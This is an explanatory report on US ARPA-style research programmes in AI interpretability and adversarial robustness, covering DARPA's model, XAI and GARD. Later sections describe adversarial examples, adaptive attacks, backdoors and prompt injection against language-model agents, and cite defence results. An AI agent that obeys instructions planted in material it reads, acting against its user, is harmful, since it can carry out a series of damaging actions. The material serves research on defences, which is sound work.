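# Government plans for ARPA-style research programmes on AI interpretability and robustness

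## What an ARPA-style programme is and which agencies are involved

An ARPA-style programme is a time-limited research programme with a stated technical goal, run by a single official who has wide discretion over whom to fund and when to stop. The format is named after the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the US Department of Defense created in 1958 and which is now the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Since 2016 the United States, and later other governments, have used or planned to use the format to address two weaknesses of artificial intelligence (AI). The first is that people often cannot tell why an AI system produced a particular output, which is the subject of interpretability research. The second is that attackers can often deliberately make a system fail, and the ability to withstand such attacks is called adversarial robustness. The main current American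 effort is AI Forge, which DARPA developed with the National Science Foundation, the government's general funder of university science.

### How DARPA runs a programme

DARPA has no laboratories. Its roughly 100 programme managers spend its budget, which DARPA puts at $4.122 billion for the 2024 fiscal year, on work by companies, universities, non-profit organisations and federal laboratories. DARPA calls these organisations "performers". *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) estimates that industry did 62% of the agency's research by value in the 2020 fiscal year and universities 18%.

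A programme starts with hiring a manager. DARPA appoints managers for two years, with a possible extension to four, and asks applicants to send a sketch of a new programme with their CV, according to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* The sketch has to follow the Heilmeier Catechism, a list of questions named after George Heilmeier, who directed the agency in the 1970s. In the version that Washington University in St. Louis (2025) reprints for its researchers, the questions cover what the applicant is trying to do (in words free of jargon), how it is done today and where current practice falls short, what is new in the approach, who cares, and what the risks, cost and duration are. The last question covers the mid-term and final "exams" that would show success. An exam for robustness is fairly easy to imagine, such as attacking the system and counting the failures, but it is much less obvious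 how to test whether a system has become understandable.

A programme manager needs only two approvals for a programme, one from the director of one of DARPA's six technical offices and one from the director of the agency (Windham, 2019, *Some Questions about the DARPA Model*). DARPA then issues a call for proposals, usually a broad agency announcement. According to DARPA's guide to these announcements (DARPA, 2023), a call for a single programme gives the technical goals, metrics and thresholds to reach but leaves the method open. DARPA may use this type of call only when it can reasonably expect proposals with differing approaches. Applicants have at least 45 days to respond. The manager can hold a meeting where potential applicants ask about the plan and look for partners, and can also invite short abstracts and tell applicants whether a full proposal is worth submitting.

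Reviewers then judge the proposals on scientific and technical merit, relevance to DARPA's mission and whether the costs are realistic. The manager may add other criteria. All reviewers must work for the government. Outside specialists may comment, but only on the parts of a proposal within their expertise. The manager reads every proposal, barring a conflict of interest, and recommends which to fund based on the reviews, the specialists' comments and his or her "own independent judgment". The office director checks that the choice fits the agency's needs and that the review followed the rules.

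DARPA can pay the winners through a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. In 1989, Congress also gave it the power to use "other transactions", which are agreements outside the government's procurement regulations. According to the Congressional Research Service, the usual reason for these agreements is that some companies with leading technology are unwilling or unable to deal with those regulations. This makes them relevant to AI developers that have done little government work.

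A programme often funds several teams at once. Suppose a manager wants image-recognition software that a painted pattern on a vehicle cannot fool. One team might train the software on examples of such attacks, another might try to prove mathematically that small changes to an image cannot alter the result, and a third might build a detector for suspicious images. Nobody knows at the start which approach will work, so the manager pays for all of them and compares the results. Windham adds that managers may bring the competing teams together at intervals to share what they have learned. In other programmes, each team builds a different part of one system, so the manager has less freedom to drop a team.

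ARPA-style programmes usually pay teams in stages. A DARPA call from September 2025, for instance, offered a first phase and an optional second one, with payments tied to milestones. Between phases, teams that have done well go on, and the programme manager can drop the others and move their money elsewhere. Directors differ in how strictly they apply milestones. Windham writes that some DARPA directors have declined to judge projects by their original milestones, which can turn out to be unrealistic, while others have required managers to get formal approval before changing one. The agency does still stop projects and whole programmes that produce nothing.

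The final step is transition, DARPA's term for putting a result into use. DARPA's own programmes go as far as proof of concept, and then a partner such as a military service or a company has to take over. The manager therefore seeks out possible users while the research is still going on. DARPA's contracts office stated in 2016 that the armed services entered into most of the agency's awards on its behalf and helped with transition.

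This way of working has drawbacks. About a quarter of the managers leave each year, and the Congressional Research Service records complaints that the turnover leads to duplicated work because staff lose track of what the agency has already tried. Managers also tend to find their successors among people they know, which can narrow the range of ideas. Some projects fail, which DARPA regards as a consequence of ambition. During the Vietnam War it funded a "mechanical elephant" for jungle transport, until a director who thought it a "damn fool" project ended it before it attracted Congress's attention.

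### Grants and government laboratories

An ARPA-style programme differs from a peer-reviewed grant, in which the researcher proposes the question, other scientists in the field assess the proposal, and the funder mostly follows their ranking. According to the Congressional Research Service, programme managers at the National Science Foundation (NSF) generally inherit existing programmes and must consult review panels, whereas DARPA managers create their own and need not use outside peer review. Federal rules require DARPA to put proposals through "a peer or scientific review process", but a review by government staff is enough.

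DARPA and NSF have become more alike in how they choose projects. In the 1960s and 1970s, according to the Good Science Project, a DARPA manager might telephone a researcher and ask whether they would like to do a project. Contracting laws later pushed the agency towards open calls. NSF, meanwhile, has recently moved towards giving its staff more discretion. McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reported that in December 2025 NSF cut the required number of reviewers for most grants from three to two, and that in some cases one of the two may be a member of its own staff. NSF's memo, which the University of Utah passed on to its researchers, listed greater flexibility for programme officers among its aims. The change came during a staff shortage, with NSF at 65% of its year-earlier staffing by February 2026, according to Cobb (2026), in *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring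 and Changes to Merit Review*. NSF officers still have a different role from DARPA managers, because a grant does not normally commit its holder to a target set by someone else or to competing with other teams for the next phase of funding.

A government can also employ the researchers itself. Permanent staff keep their knowledge from one project to the next, which DARPA finds hard to do. But a laboratory of specialists in one subject is difficult to move to another, and Windham gives DARPA's lack of internal laboratories as one reason it can change its themes. Even so, federal laboratories and other government performers did about 11% of DARPA's research in 2020.

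### The American agencies and their names

Four US bodies recur in the plans for AI. DARPA and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) are mission agencies, which fund research to serve a task of their own. DARPA's task is to create technological surprise for national security and to prevent others from doing so. IARPA belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and applies DARPA's model to the needs of the intelligence agencies. NSF supports science and engineering in general, mainly at universities. It judges proposals by their intellectual merit and their "broader impacts", meaning their benefit to society. Its governing body, the National Science Board (2026), has endorsed both criteria as suitable.

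The fourth is a centre for testing AI at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. The centre was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. It evaluates commercial models and works with companies on voluntary standards.

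The latest name comes from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It directs federal departments to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order changes the term but keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people have set. This definition would include a spam filter. AI companies and researchers, however, generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, so a federal call for research on "SI control" may not involve superhuman machines.

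The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, notes that the order doesn't change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants, but does tell the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition. Usage is mixed for now. When the Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence for science", Giella found that half of the 12 projects listed by its science office still had "AI" in their descriptions. DARPA's parent department has used the name Department of War since September 2025, but DARPA's website contains both that name and the old one.

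### What the programmes are trying to produce

Interpretability means making an AI system's behaviour and its causes understandable to people. Current systems are hard to understand because a training process, rather than an engineer, sets the rules a neural network follows. The process adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs score well, and nobody can read the resulting rules off those numbers. Understanding a system can mean different things. An analyst might want a short reason next to each recommendation to help decide whether to accept it, while an engineer might want to trace an output back to particular computations inside the network. The analyst's explanation could be clear and persuasive but still misdescribe those computations.

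Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended while someone deliberately attacks it. Software that copes well with fog and bad cameras may still fail against an attacker who has searched thousands of patterns for one that fools it, because ordinary testing samples the conditions a system is likely to meet and can miss such unlikely patterns.

In the US plans, "AI control" means techniques for building AI systems that reliably do what their operators intend. Many safety researchers use the term more narrowly, for safeguards that would hold even if the system itself were working against its operators. In its summary of AI Forge, DARPA describes the programme's aim as AI that is more reliable and predictable where the stakes are high, "understandable to its operators", and secure when an opponent is interfering.

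Assurance is evidence and argument that a system is fit for a given use, strong enough to base a decision on. A targeting aid might be perfectly robust, but if nobody can demonstrate this, the officer who has to approve its use has no better basis for deciding. Assurance is also specific to a use, so evidence that is good enough for sorting maintenance reports may be far too weak for flying an aircraft.

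### Why public money, and the first doubt about it

AI companies already do research on all of these subjects, but the argument for public funding is that some of the problems have no quick commercial return. A general method for checking what a model has learned would help a developer's rivals about as much as the developer, and few buyers of an office assistant will pay more for one that can resist attacks by a hostile army. DARPA describes the research in AI Forge as "pre-competitive", meaning it is early enough for rival companies to share the results without giving up an advantage. DARPA's stated hypothesis is that such research will speed up the adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies.

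The argument is stronger for some problems than for others. Companies lose customers if strangers can trick their products into leaking data, so they have good reason to work on common attacks. They have less reason to spend years seeking mathematical guarantees that may never be found, or working on military conditions their customers will not encounter.

The first doubt is about access, because companies hold the most capable models, most of the computing power needed to study them and most of the experts. A university team that cannot look inside a leading model has to do its interpretability research on a smaller one and hope that the findings apply to the leading ones. DARPA partly concedes this by listing among AI Forge's aims a "more robust" exchange of people and ideas between universities, frontier AI companies and government than is possible today.

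The same doubt applies to programme managers, whose technical judgement the ARPA model depends on. Windham notes that professors can take leave from their universities to serve, but DARPA usually requires company employees to resign first, and government pay is much lower than corporate pay. DARPA also requires US citizenship and a security clearance. These obstacles don't make the ARPA model unworkable for AI, since industry is already DARPA's largest group of performers and the agency has flexible agreements for firms that avoid ordinary contracts. But a research contract may not be enough to persuade a company with a leading AI model to open it to outsiders.

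A programme of three to five years can also end with good answers about models that nobody uses any more. DARPA has tried shorter projects through its AI Exploration scheme. According to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, the scheme aims to start work within three months of announcing an opportunity and to establish whether an idea is feasible within 18 months of the award. That is fast enough to keep up with the technology for a while, but it suits feasibility studies better than the slow theoretical problems for which the case for public money is strongest.

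## DARPA's Explainable AI programme, 2016 to 2021

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, or XAI, was the first large government effort to make machine-learned models understandable to their users. DARPA briefed potential applicants in August 2016, started work in May 2017 and scheduled the last evaluations for 2021. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, programme manager Gunning (2016) described the intended user as someone who depends on an AI system's recommendations or actions and needs to understand the reasons for them. For example, an intelligence analyst might use software that flags suspicious clips in a huge collection of video but raises many false alarms, which a good explanation would help the analyst spot. The aim was "appropriate" trust, meaning that users rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

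DARPA also wanted to keep the accuracy of the best models. A chart in Gunning's briefing showed deep neural networks as the most accurate and least explainable methods, with decision trees near the opposite end. Gunning and Aha later called this chart "notional" in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, so it illustrated an assumed trade-off, not measurements.

### Teams and tests

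DARPA set two kinds of problem. In data analysis, a system classifies events in images, video and text, and an analyst decides which of its recommendations to pursue. In autonomy, a system learns to carry out simulated missions, for instance with a drone. An operator reviews its explanations after each mission and decides which tasks to give it next.

Gunning expected to fund 8 to 12 teams of developers at $800,000 to $2 million a year each, and DARPA funded 11. Universities led seven of them (Berkeley, UCLA, Oregon State, Carnegie Mellon, Texas at Dallas, Texas A&M and Rutgers). Charles River Analytics, PARC, SRI International and Raytheon BBN led the other four. At the expected funding levels, the 11 teams would have cost about $9 million to $22 million a year in total. Each team had to include specialists in human-computer interaction as well as machine learning.

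A separate team under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition studied the psychology of explanation. Its literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), collected the findings that seemed most useful to the developers. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. With the psychologists' help, it wrote a template for experiments in which people do the same task with explanations, without them, with partial ones, and with an ordinary system that cannot produce them. The experiments could measure satisfaction, task performance, trust, and the user's "mental model" of how the system works. Gunning and Aha argued that such experiments were unavoidable because the value of an explanation depends on what it does for a person. In the first phase, however, each developer chose its own test problem and ran its own experiment, so the results are hard to compare.

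### How the methods produce an explanation

Some teams built models that people can read directly. The University of Texas at Dallas worked with decision trees and related models. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of simple tests, such as whether a vehicle has wheels and then whether it has more than four. The list of test results always accurately explains the classification, because the model does nothing else, but a tree with thousands of branches is too large for anyone to understand as a whole.

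Oregon State University made part of a neural network readable in a similar way. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, used a game-playing agent that had learned by trial and error to maximise its score. For each action *a* in a situation *s*, such an agent estimates the future score, Q(*s*, *a*), and takes the action with the highest estimate. A single number gives no reasons, so the team trained a separate network for each of six types of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. The total is the sum of the parts:

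Q(*s*, *a*) = Q₁(*s*, *a*) + Q₂(*s*, *a*) + … + Q₆(*s*, *a*)

A user can compare bar charts of these parts for two actions and see, for instance, that the agent attacked a fort because the expected gain outweighed the expected harm to its allies.

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that most affected the output, without changing the model. Anderson and colleagues made theirs by changing one thing in the game at a time, such as removing a tank or altering an object's health by 30%, and comparing the agent's new estimate with the old one. The larger the difference, the brighter the object on the map. For photographs, researchers can repeatedly hide random parts of the image and record which pixels need to be visible for the model to keep its answer. An attention map instead displays the weights that some networks assign to regions of an image as they process it. All of these maps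 indicate which parts of the input the model was sensitive to but not how it interpreted them, so a bright patch on a dog's ear doesn't reveal whether the model treated it as an ear.

Rutgers University explained decisions with examples from the training data. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, applied this method to a network for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in X-rays. They drew 10,000 random sets of four training images, each with two correct diagnoses and two mistaken ones. They trained a copy of the model's decision rule on each set and picked a set that led the copy to the same diagnosis as the original. They reasoned that images that teach the copy to agree with the AI should also teach a doctor to predict the AI's diagnoses.

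### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a summary by Turek, the DARPA official who later led the programme. Some 10,800 did an experiment on their own, often online, and researchers guided the other 1,900. Turek reports that people preferred systems that gave explanations. But explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to be useful, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong.

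Individual experiments gave conflicting results. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), partly funded by DARPA, tested whether explanations helped people predict the behaviour of a system that answers questions about photographs. Each of 280 online workers saw 100 photographs with the same question and predicted whether the system would answer correctly or, in a harder version, what it would answer. Some workers also saw an attention map, another kind of saliency map or a chart of the system's confidence. None of these made a statistically significant difference to the workers' accuracy, but practice with feedback did. Workers who saw the system's actual answer after each of their first 50 predictions went on to guess its exact answer 51% of the time, against 21% for workers without this feedback.

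*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions for VQA* (2021) similarly reports that attention maps made almost no difference to how well people predicted whether a system would answer correctly. People were right in 57.18% of cases without the maps and 56.87% with them, when guessing would give about 50%. However, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues at SRI and the University of California, San Diego, found in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) that explanations combining several formats improved people's predictions on the same kind of task, especially when the system's answer was wrong.

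The Rutgers group suggested that explanations might help most with mistakes because people tend to assume that a system will see what they see, and so fail to anticipate its errors. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), Yang, Vong and colleagues asked people which of two labels an image classifier had chosen. The 66 people who saw examples and saliency maps were right 55.0% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the 76 who saw no explanation. With explanations, people predicted 44.0% of the classifier's mistakes instead of 32.5%, but only 78.9% of its correct answers instead of 85.3%.

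The experiment contained twice as many wrong answers as right ones, and the overall gain from explanations depends on that unusually high error rate. If the same rates held for a classifier that was right nine times out of ten, people would correctly predict about 80% of its answers without explanations and 75% with them. The explanations could still be worth having, since missing an error often does more harm than doubting a correct answer.

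Anderson and colleagues divided 124 people with no training in AI into four groups, which saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. People who saw both described how the agent worked significantly better than people who saw neither. Eight participants, all of whom had the reward bars, noticed that the agent's estimates wrongly included penalties for attacking its own side, which it almost never did. Participants also predicted the agent's next move at 14 decision points. At three of these, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some participants complained that they had too much information.

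Turek's summary also states that radiologists could predict a diagnostic system's answers better than they could diagnose pneumothorax themselves. The participants in the Rutgers paper by Folke and colleagues were seven radiology residents and one medical student. On average, they correctly predicted the AI's diagnosis in six of eight cases. Nobody did the task without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped. Participants were willing to certify the AI for similar images in 25 of the 64 trials in which it was wrong.

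Charles River Analytics reported a gain in performance on the task itself. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, asked people to defend a base in the computer game StarCraft II with an AI helper that the researchers had deliberately made to fail in about a third of the rounds. Players could choose whether to use the helper, and after studying explanations they chose better and scored higher. Many also lured enemies away from places where the helper would fail. The researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations. Players needed a tutorial and a guided walkthrough, in which they read explanations aloud, to achieve these gains. Even then, some rejected correct explanations because a human would never fail in that way.

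*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* compared people's decisions without AI, with an AI prediction, and with both a prediction and an explanation. The AI predictions tended to make decisions more accurate, but there was no conclusive evidence that the explanations improved accuracy further. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure how well people and AI systems make decisions together, and often ask people to predict the AI's output instead. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that the usual ways of scoring people's predictions can also mislead. There is therefore better evidence that explanations can help people notice a system's mistakes than that they improve decisions.

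### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually did. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) observed that many of the programme's explanations came from a separate method applied after the model had made its decision. These explanations were therefore not guaranteed to be faithful.

The Charles River team trained an agent to play the Atari game Amidar and found that it had memorised good moves for familiar situations without learning a general rule. The agent seemed to dodge enemies by turning into side streets at the last moment, but its score fell sharply when the researchers removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited. Druce and colleagues compared the agent to an actor who storms out of a room because that is in the script. The tests showed the team how easily a convincing explanation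 can be wrong.

Critics can make the same objection to saliency maps. Suppose someone asks a system the colour of an umbrella, the map highlights the umbrella and the answer is "white". The system may have answered "white" because that was the most common answer to such questions in its training data, even though the map suggests that it examined the umbrella. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions for VQA* found that attention maps misled people, and that maps that focused on the right region were a particular difficulty when the answer was wrong. People might also design explanations to deceive. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes research by Lakkaraju and Bastani on the possibility that altered explanations could lead people to trust a faulty model.

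One way to test a saliency method is to scramble the network's learned numbers. If the method's map looks the same afterwards, it can't be showing what the network learned.

Saliency maps made by changing the input do measure how the output responds. A map may also contain information that people miss. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a small network to predict when their question-answering system would fail. It was right 65% of the time when they gave it the question and general features of the image, and 73% when they replaced the image features with saliency maps. Berkeley's team used a similar idea to improve an image classifier, comparing the evidence behind each decision with the evidence the classifier had used in training. According to Turek, this raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

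These results suggest that the maps are related to the model's behaviour. However, software read the maps in both cases, whereas DARPA had set out to help people. Some evidence suggests that better maps can help people too, since adding a second map of the regions likely to cause errors made attention maps more helpful to users.

### What lasted

According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the agency planned to finish with a library of software that others could develop for military or commercial use. The Pentagon's test office published a summary of the programme, the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), which suggests interest but does not show that the software was used. One tool was used in other research. Carnegie Mellon's team built it to inspect image classifiers for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants and a trigger sets off. Turek reports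 that a person using this tool did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020.

The programme also helped to establish explainable AI as a field. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025) credits DARPA with first formalising it, but says researchers still lack a common, precise definition of a good explanation. DARPA's emphasis on testing explanations with people had less influence. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reviewed 97 papers with such tests and concluded that user evaluations were still sparse and made hardly any use of cognitive or social science. In a talk summarised in *Explainability in Focus*, Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow asked why so many studies measure explainable AI wrongly, and recalled the programme's 2016 aim of helping users who know little about AI. AI Forge has since taken up the operator's side of the problem under the name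 "operational interpretability".

Large language models made most of the programme's systems obsolete. The question-answering system that Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested could choose from only 1,000 answers, so it made sense to ask which part of a picture led to a particular answer. A language model can write pages of text in which each word depends on the ones before it, and a heat map for every word would be too much for a reader to take in. It can also explain its answers in fluent prose, but those explanations may have little to do with the computations behind the answers. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Article by Prof. Peters in the journal Information Systems Frontiers*, which presents a review of 107 experiments with users, states that generative and agentic AI have made explanation harder, and that the link between explanations, users' perceptions and real outcomes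 is still unclear.

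## DARPA's programmes on attacks and guarantees: GARD, AIQ, SABER and CLARA

In 2019, while the XAI teams were studying explanations, DARPA launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which ran until 2024 and looked for defences against attackers who manipulate an AI system's inputs. DARPA has since added three smaller programmes. Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) seeks mathematical guarantees of what a model can do. SABER tests whether attacks work on military vehicles and drones in the field. CLARA combines machine learning with software that reasons from explicit rules.

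### How small changes fool a classifier

DARPA (2019) announced GARD with the example of an altered stop sign. A person would still have recognised it, but a self-driving car's software misclassified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. An input deliberately changed to make a model fail is called an adversarial example.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness *x* between 0 and 1. A classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight *w* that it learned in training, and adds up the results:

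*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀₀

The classifier outputs "stop sign" if the score *s* is positive and "speed limit" if it is negative. In this example, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a stop sign scores 0.5.

An attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01, or 1% of the brightness range, and brighten every other pixel by the same amount. Most people would not notice the change. Each pixel's change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 1, from 0.5 to −0.5, and the answer becomes "speed limit".

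Random noise of the same strength would almost never have this effect. About half of the random changes would raise the score and half would lower it, so they would mostly cancel and typically shift the total by about 0.01. DARPA therefore excluded research on resistance to ordinary noise from its 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*.

A neural network combines pixels in a far more complicated way, but for very small changes its output usually behaves much like this sum. An attacker can therefore calculate which way to nudge each pixel.

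### Training against the worst case

The best-known defence, adversarial training, prepares a model for the most harmful change an attacker could make within some limit. Its objective is:

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*_*θ*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is a training image, *y* is its correct label and *f*_*θ* is a model with weights *θ*. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker adds a change *δ* to the image, whose size ‖*δ*‖ may not exceed *ε*. The inner part of the formula is the largest loss that any allowed change can cause. The outer part minimises the average of this worst-case loss over the training images by adjusting the weights.

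In the example, *ε* is 0.01 per pixel and the absolute values of the weights add up to 100, so the attacker can lower the score by at most 0.01 × 100 = 1. Training would have to find weights that make stop signs score higher than the largest possible shift, perhaps by giving less weight to pixels that carry little information.

Large neural networks have no such shortcut. The training software has to search for a harmful change to each image, update the weights, and search again, which makes training slow. The search can also miss the worst change, so a model that resists every change it finds may still be vulnerable.

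DARPA's call described this approach as powerful because it should work against any attack method that stays within the limit. But it protects only against changes that are small by the chosen measure. In the example, a sticker that covers 200 pixels and changes each by 0.5 could also shift the score by 1. The sticker affects only 2% of the image, but it changes each of those pixels by 50 times the limit. Training a model to withstand faint changes across the whole image doesn't expose it to changes like this.

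Adversarial training was the baseline that GARD's teams had to beat. DARPA wanted defences against whole classes of attack, including attacks that use objects placed in front of a camera, and ruled out proposals that dealt only with particular attacks.

### What GARD's teams did

DARPA planned GARD as a 48-month programme in three phases. Hava Siegelmann was programme manager at the time of the call, but Bruce Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, took over shortly before the work began. In an interview for the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*, Draper said GARD had about 15 partners. Universities developed most of the defences, and companies did most of the work on testing.

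The theory teams studied what makes a model vulnerable and how well any defence could work with a given amount of computing power. Other teams built defences and tested them on still images and on either sound or video. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of these teams, and Intel was the main contractor for the four-year, multimillion-dollar project. According to I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks*, they worked on "coherence techniques" for recognising objects, which broadly means checking whether a detected object fits the rest of the scene.

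Separate teams built the software for testing the defences, since DARPA did not allow any organisation to work on both. A government evaluator designed the tests, which varied in how much the attacker knew. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the model in full, including its weights. In a black-box test, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, and in a blind test the attacker cannot do even that. Some tests involved tampering with the training data. This can plant a backdoor, the subject of IARPA's TrojAI programme.

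DARPA set numerical targets based on four measurements of accuracy. *N* is the model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, and *P* is its accuracy under attack with no defence. *B* is its accuracy under attack with a baseline defence such as adversarial training, and *M* its accuracy under attack with the new defence. DARPA combined them into two scores:

success rate = (*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*)

improvement over baseline = (*M* − *P*) / (*B* − *P*)

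Suppose an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 10%, the baseline defence restores it to 30%, and a new defence restores it to 70%. The new defence recovers 60 of the 80 lost points, a success rate of 0.75. The baseline recovers 20, so the improvement over the baseline is 3. These results would meet DARPA's second-phase targets for images, which were a success rate of 0.7 and an improvement of 2. The final target was a success rate above 0.95, which in this example would require more than 86% accuracy under attack.

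For sound and video, DARPA also wanted a final improvement over baseline of more than 100. A new defence can reach this score only if the baseline recovers less than 1% of the lost accuracy, unless the new defence makes the model more accurate than it was before the attack. Meeting the target therefore depended at least as much on how badly existing defences worked as on how good the new ones were. DARPA's *GARD*, a summary of the completed programme, lists the tools the programme produced but gives no results against any of these targets.

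### Adaptive attacks

Both scores also depend on the attack used in the test. A defence can look strong only because the attack was designed for a model without it. An adaptive attacker learns how the defence works and looks for a way around it. If a defence smooths images before the model classifies them, for instance, the attacker looks for changes that survive the smoothing.

For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), researchers chose thirteen published defences and read each paper and its source code for reasons the defence might fail. They then built an attack on each defence based on what they had found, and got around all thirteen. They concluded that the original tests had been too weak to support the claims made for the defences, but not that the underlying ideas were worthless. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) similarly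 concluded that tests without adaptive attackers are "of very limited utility".

GARD took up this lesson only in part. Its rules required teams to use published attacks and not develop new ones. The testers added attacks as other researchers published them, and adapted them to each test. This kept the programme from producing new attacks, but the most dangerous attack on a new defence is often designed specifically for it, so nobody will have published it yet.

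DARPA (2021) explained that developers often believed a defence would work against a wide range of attacks, but then found that it failed when an attack varied slightly. Google's contribution to GARD addressed this problem with a set of practice defences that were based on common ideas and known to be broken. Researchers could attack them to learn how to test a defence properly.

### What GARD achieved

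GARD made four resources public, including the practice defences. Armory is a platform for running the same attacks on different defences under controlled conditions, intended mainly for people who test AI systems before an organisation uses them. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) gives developers both attacks and defences. It predates GARD, but IBM and others extended it with DARPA funding. APRICOT is a dataset for studying printed patches that mislead object detectors.

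In March 2024, Turek announced that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the armed forces (DefenseScoop, *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, 2024). The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD for the 2024 fiscal year and nothing for 2025, as the programme was ending. Draper expected work to continue on ART at IBM and on Armory at Two Six Technologies, a defence contractor. The transition is better documented than XAI's, although the handover alone does not show that any system in service became harder to attack.

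GARD's scientific results fell short of the guarantees promised in its name. Draper said in 2023, about a year before GARD ended, that the practice of defending AI was still ahead of the theory. In cryptography, engineers can calculate roughly how much harder a longer key makes a code to break, and Draper noted that AI security had no equivalent. Draper also did not expect anyone to find a single defence that would work forever. Making a model more robust generally reduces its accuracy somewhat, so developers may reasonably choose a different balance for a film recommendation service than for a self-driving car. GARD gave them better ways to measure this trade-off, but no way to predict how a model would perform against an attack that nobody had tried.

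### Language models and agents

GARD's teams could choose to work on text, but the programme concentrated on images, sound and video. Its mathematical description of an attack is hard to apply to language. A small change to an image usually doesn't change its meaning, but inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Attackers also don't need to keep their text close to a harmless original. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material such as a web page or an email, hoping that an AI agent will obey them instead of its user. Because agents can do things like send messages or buy things, an attack may cause a long series of harmful actions instead of one wrong label.

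Training against the worst case can still be useful. *WARD* (2026) describes a similar method for training a guard model that screens what a web-browsing agent reads. In an inner loop, an attacking model writes injections until some get past the guard, and in an outer loop the guard is trained on those. The limit *ε* has no direct counterpart here. Instead, a validator discards injections that do not serve the attacker's goal or would look out of place on the page, which is a much vaguer limit than a maximum change per pixel.

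The lesson about adaptive attackers applies directly to language models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by researchers working on Google's models, observes that many academic tests of defences against prompt injection still used attacks that did not adapt, and warns that such tests overestimate security.

*CausalArmor* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded 88.87% of the time against an undefended agent running on Gemini 3 Pro. The attacker could read the conversation and change the agent's database, more access than most real attackers would have. Filters that looked for suspicious text stopped some attacks but also blocked so much harmless material that the agent became less useful. The paper's own defence, which estimates whether untrusted text is driving the agent's actions, did much better.

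Other defences have also done well in adaptive tests. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports consistently low attack success on an agent using GPT-4.1, even after an automated search adapted the attacks to the defence. However, the search used one method, and another attacker might find an attack it missed.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) separates what an agent is allowed to do from what it can be persuaded to say or believe. The researchers proved that text from an untrusted source could not authorise an action, and none of 12 adaptive attempts to do so succeeded. Their defence against misleading text held in 94% of fixed tests and 87% of adaptive ones, though the adaptive test had only 30 scenarios, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 70% and 95%. At present, researchers can guarantee some limits on an agent's permissions but can only measure how often the model resists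 manipulation.

### AIQ and the search for guarantees

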